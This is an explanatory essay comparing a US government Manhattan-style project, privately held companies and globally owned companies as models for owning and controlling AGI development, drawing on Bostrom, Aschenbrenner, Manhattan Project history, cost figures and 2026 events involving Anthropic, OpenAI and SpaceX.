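# Who should own and control AGI development: a US government project, a privately held company or a globally owned company

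## The question, the three models and the terms needed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Several companies are trying to build it, and some writers on AI policy would rather the US government did. The debate over who should own and control the work is mostly about three options. The first is a US government project modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The second is a privately held company, owned by its founders, staff and selected investors. The third is a globally owned company, with shareholders in many countries, who could be private investors, governments or both.

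The philosopher Nick Bostrom framed this comparison in a working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), in which he tentatively favours global ownership. Under his version, open global investment (OGI), one or more AGI companies would be open to investors worldwide, regulated by government and protected against seizure. He says he wrote the paper less from strong conviction than to give people a worked-out option to compare with others. He mostly compares OGI with a national project and with international bodies such as CERN, the European physics laboratory. He discusses the privately held company only briefly, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had that form when he wrote.

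### Why ownership matters

Who owns the maker of a product usually matters little to anyone else. If a firm makes a bad phone, customers buy a different brand, regulators order a recall and courts award damages. These checks work because the firm has competitors, its product can do only a limited range of things, and officials have time to react.

AGI may not fit that description. A company whose AI could do most intellectual work might earn enormous profits with few employees. The same AI, even if nobody designed it for war, could help plan military operations, fly drones, speed up weapons research and break into computer networks. Bostrom adds that a large enough gap in economic growth between countries would probably become a gap in military power. Wealth or military capability could also bring political power. A private owner with that much of both would have leverage over the officials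 meant to regulate it, and a government that owned the AI would be regulating itself.

Bostrom treats ownership and public rules as two halves of the question. The host government, meaning the government of the country where the project is based, can regulate AGI whoever owns it, but he gives a good reason to think that the owner still matters. Legislatures and agencies need time to write rules. If AI passes from human level to far beyond it within a short period, whoever is in charge at that moment will have to make many decisions on their own judgement, before regulations are ready. The faster AI advances, the more depends on the values and competence of a few people, and owners have a large part in choosing those people. This argument depends on AI advancing quickly. If AGI develops over decades, governments have time to bind any owner with rules, and the choice between the three models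 matters less.

States and AI companies are already in conflict. After a public clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, President Trump ordered all US agencies in February 2026 to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic sued. Three months later Pope Leo XIV, in his first encyclical, repeatedly warned of the danger of so much power and data in so few private hands. If the government had owned Claude, there would have been no separate company to clash with the Pentagon or take it to court. Whether that counts for or against a national project depends on whether one worries more about private power or state power.

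### Control, representation and accountability

Control is the power to decide what the project builds, releases, withholds or stops. Representation is about whose interests can be brought into those decisions, and how much weight they get. Accountability is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can judge them and impose a penalty. People often confuse these terms, for example by assuming that a government project must be democratic because voters elect the government.

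At SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, a person can have representation without control. If a retired city clerk's pension fund in New York buys SpaceX shares, she has some representation, because the fund can vote those shares and complain on her behalf. Before the company sold shares to the public, the public pension officials Levine, DiNapoli and Frost objected in their *Letter to SpaceX* that outside shareholders would carry most of the economic exposure without a matching voice. But neither the clerk nor her fund has control, because Elon Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the sale, according to SpaceX's preliminary prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

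Musk therefore controls SpaceX, and inside the company he answers to nobody. According to Fortune (2026), only the holders of one type of share can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he controls those votes. Courts and regulators can still hold him accountable. By contrast, two of the letter's signatories, New York City Comptroller Mark Levine and New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, are elected, so voters can remove them, but they cannot decide anything at SpaceX.

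A citizen under a national project would be in roughly the same position as the clerk. She would have one vote among more than 150 million in electing the politicians who appoint the people who run the project.

### How companies work

A share normally entitles its owner to part of the profits and a vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors rather than running the company themselves, and the board hires and can dismiss the chief executive. Under US corporate law, directors owe a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests ahead of their own. Shareholders can sue directors who breach these duties, but they seldom win when they challenge an ordinary business decision, because courts defer to directors who acted in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest.

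A company can also pull the two rights apart by issuing several share classes, types of share with their own rights to votes and profits. At SpaceX a Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten, and the Class B holders elect a majority of the board by themselves. The arithmetic is worth a moment. Suppose that a fraction *b* of all shares carries *k* votes each and the rest carry one vote each. The holders of the stronger class then have

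*kb* / (*kb* + 1 − *b*)

of the votes. With ten votes a share, they need only a little over one eleventh of the shares, about 9%, for a majority. Bostrom's sketch of an AGI company includes, purely as an illustration, a class with 1,000 votes a share, and there about 0.1% is enough. A list of who receives the profits can therefore be a very poor guide to who makes the decisions.

Bostrom notes that the directors of an ordinary US company already have considerable freedom to consider things other than immediate profit. In a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, considering such things is part of the directors' job. According to Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, Anthropic's board has to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of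 advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This requirement is loose, because a board can weigh the public interest and still choose profit. Under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the board balanced these interests. Bostrom lists such lawsuits among the ways foreign governments could influence an AGI company, but those governments would have to become investors first.

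It also matters whether a company's shares trade on a stock exchange. A privately held company chooses its investors and can keep most of its affairs confidential. A listed company has to publish audited accounts and describe its main risks, which gives outsiders information to judge it by. Competitors can read the same documents, and Bostrom gives this as one reason AI companies had preferred to stay private.

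### How government programmes work

A government programme has no shareholders and usually no board. Congress funds it through appropriations, which are laws that set money aside for a purpose. The US Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without one, so Congress can shrink a programme, attach conditions to it or end it by withholding funds. Orders pass from the president through a cabinet secretary to the programme's director, and the president can dismiss most of the senior officials in that chain.

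Congressional oversight of the work is demanding on paper. Committees can demand documents and compel officials to testify, and they receive reports from inspectors general, the watchdogs inside departments, and from the Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress. A company's shareholders have no power quite as strong as compelling testimony.

Secrecy weakens democratic control of a government project because fewer people can judge its decisions. Once officials classify a programme, only people with a security clearance and a need to know may learn the details. For the most sensitive military programmes, the secretary of defense can waive parts of the usual reports to Congress and give the information only to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. Those few legislators may not share it with voters or most of their colleagues. Congress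 still controls the funding, but most members who vote on it do not know what it pays for. There is a real case for such secrecy with AGI, since a thief or a foreign spy who copied the system would gain its capabilities.

### The three models

The table sets out the pure form of each model.

| | National project | Privately held company | Globally owned company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | The US government | Founders, staff and selected investors | Private investors, governments or both, across many countries |
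| **Decision-maker** | The president and appointed officials | The chief executive, and a board that the main voting shareholders choose | The chief executive, and a board that shareholders elect worldwide |
| **Funder** | Taxpayers, through Congress | Selected investors, lenders and customers | Share buyers around the world, including state funds; lenders and customers |
| **Overseer** | Congress, inspectors general and courts, within the limits of secrecy | The board, the host government's regulators and courts | The board, shareholders, the host government's regulators and courts, and other governments within their own borders |

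Each column is an ideal type in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, a simplified form to compare real cases with. "Ideal" here does not mean "best". Bostrom uses the term this way for open global investment and regards the situation in mid-2025 as an imperfect approximation of that model.

Real arrangements combine features of different models. Private shareholders own the weapons makers Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, but the US government steers both companies closely. It is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, stations staff at their plants, and can make them fill its orders first under the Defense Production Act. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been publicly traded for two decades and Meta for more than one, but a few people still hold the controlling stakes.

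Some proposals deliberately combine the models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would jointly train the most advanced AI at heavily guarded sites. He argued that it could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a project run by the big technology companies or a single state. He also argued that if costs kept rising as they had, only the richest companies and states would soon be able to afford frontier training runs.

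### Who owned the leading developers in December 2026

Most of the leading American developers now have public shareholders. Alphabet and Meta were already listed. SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 and began trading on 12 June at a market value of $1.96 trillion, according to an Associated Press story, WTOP News' *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire* (2026). Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still privately held. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026), but has since postponed the listing until the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising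 Continues* (2026). In China, Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is also listed. In 2025, Bostrom knew of no national government openly running a frontier project, and the best-known developers are still companies.

Bostrom suggested a possible reason for this shift in 2025, when he wrote that AI companies could still raise enough from private investors, but that fewer and fewer of those investors would be able to pay as costs rose into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Of the four private developers he named (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence), two have since joined the stock market, xAI as part of SpaceX. OpenAI's difficulty raising money also fits his account. EconoTimes reported that the company had cut the sum it was seeking from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, after investors showed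 less interest than it expected. This doesn't prove that the need for capital drove the listings, since early investors and staff also want a way to sell their shares. A listing also doesn't settle who makes a company's decisions, because different classes of shares can carry different voting rights, and Anthropic has five classes.

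## A US government project on the Manhattan pattern

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, and his teams exploded the first atomic bomb less than three years later. That speed is part of the appeal of a national project for AGI. But its supporters, who include people with very different politics, argue mainly that the government should control a technology with so much military power.

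### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the best-known version of the case in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He presented it mainly as a forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the leading AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He found it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a startup develop superintelligence (AI much smarter than people), and he thought the government would be right to step in.

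His first reason is that democracies put their armed forces under elected governments, and he expected superintelligence to be the most powerful weapon of all, at least at first. In his view, the radical choice is to leave it with a company, which means "taking a bet on private AI CEOs wielding military power". Courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the US government. The AI companies' governance structures, he wrote, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He didn't name the case, but a few months earlier OpenAI's nonprofit board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken him back within days. This is a good argument against giving a chief executive the final say over a weapon, but it doesn't show that the government must own the developer. Private companies already design and build most American weapons without deciding when to use them.

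Aschenbrenner also worried about theft. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. He doubted that a private company could keep them from Chinese intelligence without strict vetting of staff, constant monitoring and guarded data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the result of a year's work on how to secure such a project, says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab already. Research by the RAND Corporation, which Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) cites in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that developers may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights unless the government helps. Again, the government could help without owning the developers, just as it already helps weapons makers protect their secrets.

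The safety argument depends more on having a single project. Competing companies have a reason to cut corners, because one that pauses to fix a problem may lose its place to one that doesn't. A single project that was months ahead of its foreign rivals could use some of that lead to make its systems safe. Hastings-Woodhouse likewise argues that one project could set one standard for when to stop, without a less careful American competitor undercutting it. Aschenbrenner accepted that regulation might be enough if AI advanced slowly, and admitted that he wasn't confident the government would be competent.

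A national project would still have foreign competitors. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared such a project with leaving AI to lightly regulated companies. They rated the risk of misuse by malicious people as low under a national project, because fewer people would have access to dangerous systems, and high under the companies. They rated the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases, and the risks of war and of a bad political order becoming permanent as higher under the national project. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to dangerous AI development, and their ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Even so, the ratings show that a person can accept much of what Aschenbrenner says about companies and still reject his remedy.

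In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). According to Axios (2025), the proposal came when both parties wanted to outcompete China and neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned much regulation of AI. The specific measures were milder than the name suggests. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides which orders suppliers must fill first. Neither measure would transfer ownership, and the recommendation contains nothing about safety or who would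 oversee the work.

The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argued from the left for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". He quotes a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and he finds it damning that people with such views keep building it. Outsiders can't see into the labs to tell whether the danger is real or the companies are exaggerating it to attract investors. *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier piece in his newsletter, adds that only the state has power comparable to the industry's, and that the industry is trying to make the state dependent on AI.

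Ackerman and Aschenbrenner agree that no private person should control AGI, but Aschenbrenner wants the state to win a race, while Ackerman wants the public to take power back from a small group of owners. Ackerman also objects that AI is becoming embedded in what he calls the "Security State", and a project on the Manhattan pattern would give that part of government control of AI. His argument therefore depends more than Aschenbrenner's on some assurance that the public would control the project.

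### The forms it could take and the legal routes

The Manhattan Project bought or compulsorily acquired land, built new plants and hired firms to run them, without nationalizing any company. This was possible in 1942 because most of the relevant knowledge was in universities. Most of the relevant knowledge about AI in 2026 is inside a few companies, so a national project would have to take them over, compete with them, combine them or hire them.

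Several of these routes would rely on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the Act as a collection of separate powers, some narrow and some potentially broad, though people often take it for a power to nationalize industry. The president can direct where scarce goods go, fund new production, and require a company to accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. The Act doesn't mention taking shares in a company, as Senator Jack Reed noted at a hearing that Lawfare covered.

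Seizure has the weakest legal basis. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills against their owners' wishes, and the Supreme Court found the seizure unlawful. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts that case with the Trump administration's recent share purchases, to which the companies consented. The Defense Production Act then let the president requisition property, but Truman's lawyers called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis, and Congress let the power lapse in 1953. A section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory military order. Congress had factories in mind, and it's unclear whether a court would apply the section to an AI model.

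A new law would be safer for the government, but the Constitution would still require just compensation. Ackerman's proposal conflicts with that requirement, because he writes in a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that the owners should get nothing. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026) argues that the current law matters less than lawyers suppose, because a sufficiently motivated government can change it. jhallard, who worked on the technical side of such a lab, is more interested in what would happen after a takeover, and calls labs "fickle and temperamental beasts". Soldiers could occupy an AI company's offices and data centres, but they couldn't stop its researchers from resigning.

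Congress could create a new government laboratory instead of seizing private companies. Los Alamos works this way today, with the Department of Energy owning it and a contractor running it. The new laboratory would have difficulty getting enough chips and good researchers while private companies compete for both. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act to direct computing power to the project, which could in effect ban the largest training runs elsewhere. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

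A merger would keep the existing teams together. Antitrust law normally stops competitors from combining like this, but Congress could write an exemption. The Defense Production Act also lets companies make government-approved voluntary agreements for national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. A merger might not be fully voluntary, however, if the alternative were a compulsory order.

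A public-private partnership needs the least new legislation. Aschenbrenner thought the government might come to work with the AI companies much as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and the commission's multiyear contracts would fit this model. In Belfield's partnership with allied countries, governments would start with a pilot project to test the arrangement, invest more as they learned from it and bring in the remaining projects later. The companies could still own the AI under a partnership, so the contract would have to specify who may order its release or stop its training.

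The government tested some of these powers in its clash with Anthropic in February 2026. The company's military contract barred the use of its AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company lifted those restrictions. Some experts told the Associated Press that using the Act this way would be unprecedented. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that whether the Act allowed this depended on what exactly the Pentagon demanded, and that the law's ambiguities could help either side. The administration apparently dropped the threat within days in favour of the supply chain risk designation, according to Lawfare, so no court decided the question.

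The threat had critics in more than one party. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress hadn't passed the law "to extort American companies" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), Grabow of the libertarian Cato Institute complained that presidents of both parties had turned a wartime measure into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Ackerman hopes to use the same law to take over the companies.

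The government may not need to own anything. *Soft Nationalization* predicts that it will add one form of control after another as its security concerns grow, and take full ownership only as a last resort. Events in 2026 fit this prediction better than Aschenbrenner's merger, though his deadline hasn't passed. By July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In October a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, said the government would use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that didn't cooperate, according to *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* (The Information).

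Such control can be harder to oversee than a national project, which would at least need a budget from Congress. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's framework for new models as effectively a licensing system. In mid-October the administration still hadn't published the framework, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

### What a careful design would contain

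Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance to propose seven safety features that could reduce the dangers if the government centralized AGI development. She takes no position on whether the government should do so.

Most of them support one procedure. Before the project trained a new model, and again before its own staff used the model or gave it access to more systems, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. A civilian-led board of technical experts would have to approve it by a supermajority vote. Between these checkpoints, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt.

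To give the board early warning of problems, teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up computing by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could challenge it anonymously through a representative. An internal audit team would check whether people followed the rules, and a separate group would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse keeps this group apart from the people who manage the risks, who might be tempted to make the estimates fit their plans. The remaining features are a team that tracks rival countries and prepares for crises, a project on ways to verify international agreements, and limits on how far AI systems may speed up the project's own research.

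She models the board's membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy can reject, so Congress would have to give the AGI board a legal veto.

This design is stricter than anything the Manhattan Project had, but it conflicts with the reason many people want a national project, which is to race China. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems far more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely. A Congress that had funded the project to win that race might not accept them. The board's authority would also be limited to technical safety, so it could block a training run but couldn't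 decide what the president did with a finished AGI.

### How the Manhattan Project worked

The government was slow to start. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, as Aschenbrenner recounts. In October 1941 Roosevelt limited decisions on atomic policy to six people, who became known as the Top Policy Group. They were Roosevelt, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the army chief of staff George Marshall, and two scientists who ran wartime research, Vannevar Bush and James Conant.

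When Groves took over, a smaller Military Policy Committee supervised him. Bush chaired it, with Conant as his alternate, and the army and navy had one member each. Groves carried out the committee's decisions and proposed many of them himself. Within days of his appointment, he secured the right to claim the highest wartime priority for materials. A DX rating would give an AI project similar priority.

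Private companies that knew how to run large plants did most of the industrial work, but the government owned the plants and the bomb. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California managed Los Alamos under contract. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and very few of them knew what they were making.

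Most of Congress didn't know about the project either. At first the money came from the president's emergency funds and from broad army accounts with names that didn't reveal its purpose. By early 1944 the sums were too large to hide without help from Congress. In February, Stimson, Marshall and Bush told three House leaders about the project, and in June they told four senators. The legislators agreed to get the funding approved without debate, and their colleagues voted for it without knowing what it was for. The following year, five members of the House Appropriations Committee visited Oak Ridge after one of them pressed for an explanation of the spending.

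Harry Truman's experience shows how this weakened oversight. As a senator he led an investigation of waste in war spending, and in 1943 his staff began asking about Hanford. Stimson asked him to stop, and Truman agreed. He still wasn't told about the project when he became vice president in January 1945. Stimson told him about a powerful new explosive on 12 April, the day Roosevelt died, but Stimson and Groves didn't fully brief him until 25 April. Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that even the vice president didn't know about the project, which is true of Truman but not of his predecessor, Wallace. Access therefore depended on Roosevelt's choice and didn't come with the office.

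The project kept its secrets from Congress much better than from the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence knew about the project well before Truman did, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave it details of the bomb's design. This weakens the argument that a national project would stop spies. Guards, censors and background checks didn't stop cleared staff who wanted to help the Soviet Union. These measures may still have kept out other spies, and an AI company with weaker security could be worse at stopping them.

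The project also continued after its original purpose was gone. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for that reason.

In May 1945, with the bomb nearly finished, Stimson set up the Interim Committee, made up of himself and seven other officials and scientists, to advise on the bomb's use and on atomic policy after the war. A panel of four physicists, including Fermi and the Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, advised the committee. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later a group led by James Franck at the project's Chicago laboratory argued in the Franck Report that a surprise attack would destroy trust and start an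 arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb first in an uninhabited place. The four physicists replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and the committee kept its recommendation. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that technical experts need full membership and binding votes. But the panel agreed with the committee, so who chose the experts mattered more than whether they could vote, and binding votes for those four physicists wouldn't have changed the outcome.

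Groves drafted the order for the attacks, and it allowed the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. Truman did not require his express approval for further atomic bombings until 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki.

Lasting civilian control came a year later. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, which made the government the sole owner of bomb material. On 1 January 1947 the project's plants passed to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members needed the Senate's approval. Congress also created a joint committee with a legal right to information about the commission's work. These changes improved accountability, but Congress made them after the most important decisions. If an AGI project followed the same order, legislators might begin to oversee it only after the system existed and the president had begun to use it. Aschenbrenner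 thinks an AGI project shouldn't repeat the Manhattan Project's secrecy from Congress, and suggests that the Senate should confirm its key officials.

### Apollo's open budget

The Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon in 1969, was also a race against a rival state, but the government ran it in public. President Kennedy asked Congress for the money in a televised speech in May 1961. Congress then debated the civilian space agency NASA's budget every year. It rose to more than 4% of federal spending in the mid-1960s, and Congress cut it well before the first landing.

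In January 1967 a spacecraft fire killed three astronauts during a ground test. NASA published a long investigation, and committees in both houses of Congress held hearings. Senator Walter Mondale revealed an earlier internal review that had criticised the spacecraft's main contractor. NASA redesigned the craft and didn't fly another crew for 21 months, even though the Soviet Union was still competing. So a government project can stop for safety during a race. It probably helped that the deaths were public and that Congress knew whom to question.

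Apollo needed less secrecy than an AGI project would, because a country that stole the plans for a Moon rocket would still have had to build one, while a stolen AI model is ready to use. But a government can keep a technology secret without hiding the programme or its cost. The United States publishes a budget for its nuclear weapons programme every year and still classifies the designs. An AGI project could protect its weights in the same way, while Congress publicly debated its purpose, its cost and its board's powers.

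### The cost, then and now

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion through 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. According to CBS News, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 stock market listing, more than twice as much.

Spending on computing is larger still. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres and chips, and early in 2026 they announced plans to spend more than $600 billion that year. At that rate they would spend the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's entire cost about every three weeks. This comparison somewhat overstates the companies' effort, because much of the computing serves customers rather than training new models, and because the economy has grown. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of US economic output in its most expensive year, which today would be about $125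 billion. By either measure, private companies are spending several times as much on AI computing as the government spent on the bomb.

A national project wouldn't have to match all of this. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the data centre for a leading training run in 2030 would need five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses, and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Aschenbrenner expected a trillion-dollar computing cluster.

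Sums like these would be very hard to hide. The Manhattan Project took about 1% of federal spending in 1945, when the government was spending enormous amounts on the war. A $600 billion-a-year project would cost more than half as much as the defence budget. Congress would have to vote for it openly, and the data centres would be visible from the air. This should reassure people who fear a repeat of 1944, although Congress could still know little about what the system could do.

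A partnership would also cost the government less than a purely public project. AI companies pay for much of their computing with money from investors and customers. If the government took over the companies and closed their services to the public, it would have to pay for the computing without the income from customers, and compensate the former owners. A partnership could keep the private money, but investors would expect profits and some influence in return, so the project would no longer answer only to the government.

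### A bomb or electricity

The comparison with the bomb assumes that AGI is mainly a weapon. Electricity may be a better comparison. It gives countries that have it an enormous military advantage, but the US government never started a Manhattan Project for it, or for steel, computers or jet engines. The military buys these on the open market and keeps secret only the last steps of turning them into weapons. A foreign engineer who understands electricity and jet engines still can't build a stealth bomber without the classified design.

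If AGI is like this, a national project is unnecessary and probably harmful. Companies would sell general intelligence to everyone, and the military would add its own secret data, software and weapons. Hospitals and manufacturers wouldn't have to wait for the government to release the technology. On this view, nuclear weapons are the exception among military technologies because the government has to control so much of the work that goes into them.

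Supporters of a national project can reply that electricity can't be stolen in a useful form, whereas a spy who copies the weights of an advanced model gets a working system that may be able to write software, plan operations and carry out research with little further work. AI also has a point of control that electricity lacks, because the most advanced models need huge numbers of specialised chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making these chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for the nuclear-related goods that governments monitor. This supports strict controls on the chips and strong protection of the weights, but governments could do both without owning the companies.

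The disagreement comes down to how much someone would have to add to a general model to make it a weapon. In 2024, models needed a lot of extra software to do long tasks, so the comparison with electricity looked strong. It looks weaker now that companies sell models that work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks themselves. If a general model could do serious military harm as soon as its training ended, the government would have a good case for controlling the most advanced models, though perhaps not older ones.

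Aschenbrenner accepts part of the objection. He expects companies to develop civilian uses freely "once the initial peril has passed", as they did with nuclear power and jet aircraft. But under a national project, the government would decide when the peril had passed, and declaring it over would end the government's monopoly. Congress did not let private companies own nuclear reactors until 1954, nine years after the war.

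## A privately held company

In a privately held company, a few founders, directors and investors would decide when AGI was safe to release and who could use it. OpenAI is still privately held, and Anthropic and xAI were until 2026. Supporters base their case partly on objections to government control, but they also claim some advantages over publicly traded companies.

### The case for private ownership

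A private company can decide quickly. This would matter most in the fastest stages of AGI development, which Bostrom compares to a military campaign. A chief executive backed by a small board can cancel a training run the same day, without persuading a congressional committee or explaining the lost income to the stock market.

Bostrom also lists reasons why several leading AI companies were still private in 2025. A listed company may reveal its plans to competitors, and its founders may lose control or spend their time on investors instead of research. It also attracts activist investors, who buy shares to press for changes, and faces more scrutiny from whistleblowers, regulators and courts. Bostrom doesn't consider the cost of complying with stock market rules an important reason, since about $100 million a year is little to a company worth hundreds of billions.

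A company with unusual commitments would also find them hard to explain to stock market analysts. OpenAI, for example, promises in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Bostrom gives the example of a company that gives up billions of dollars because it sees a 40% chance that its AI models are conscious. Investors whom the founders had chosen for sharing their aims might accept such a decision.

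This is probably the best argument for private ownership, because making AI safe can mean delaying or abandoning a profitable product. But Bostrom lists things that companies want to avoid, and the rest of the world may want some of them, such as employees who protect the public by reporting hidden dangers.

OpenAI used the safety argument in 2026. When it filed for a listing in June, it was still weighing the advantages of staying private, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing safety and alignment work, according to *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026). He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

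There are also less flattering explanations. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation, and OpenAI has since had difficulty raising money. These explanations could all be true. But Amodei called on AI companies to slow down before Altman did, according to *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026), and he still took Anthropic public in November, so he evidently didn't think that caution required staying private.

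The other main argument for private ownership is competition between companies. Adam Thierer makes it in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He describes markets as a process of discovery, in which companies try many ideas and find out which work. If the government owned AI companies, officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the government to own half of each large AI company, and to reports that Trump administration officials had discussed taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. He rejects partial stakes as firmly as outright nationalization, and would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and general regulation.

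Thierer's argument supports a listed company as much as a privately held one. It also partly conflicts with the argument about giving up profit for safety. When competition is strong, a company that holds back a harmful product may lose the business to another company, as Bostrom points out, however patient its investors are. When competition is weak, the company has room to be careful, but it no longer risks losing business if it is careless.

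Secrecy also has drawbacks. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* proposes a compromise between secrecy and publishing everything, in which the public would know what the latest systems can do. The writer used to think that announcing progress towards AGI would make rivals race harder, but now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway, and expects the Chinese government to learn what is happening even if the American public doesn't. A private company could tell the public what its systems can do without listing its shares, but private ownership doesn't require it to.

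### Nonprofits, public benefit corporations and trusts

Founders who worry about the profit motive have tried to write a public purpose into their companies' structures. How well this works depends largely on who can enforce the purpose and who can change it.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, with no shareholders and the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. When it needed more money, it set up for-profit subsidiaries and sold stakes in them, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that investors agreed to limit their profits to at most 100 times what they put in, and that OpenAI advised them to think of the money "in the spirit of a donation".

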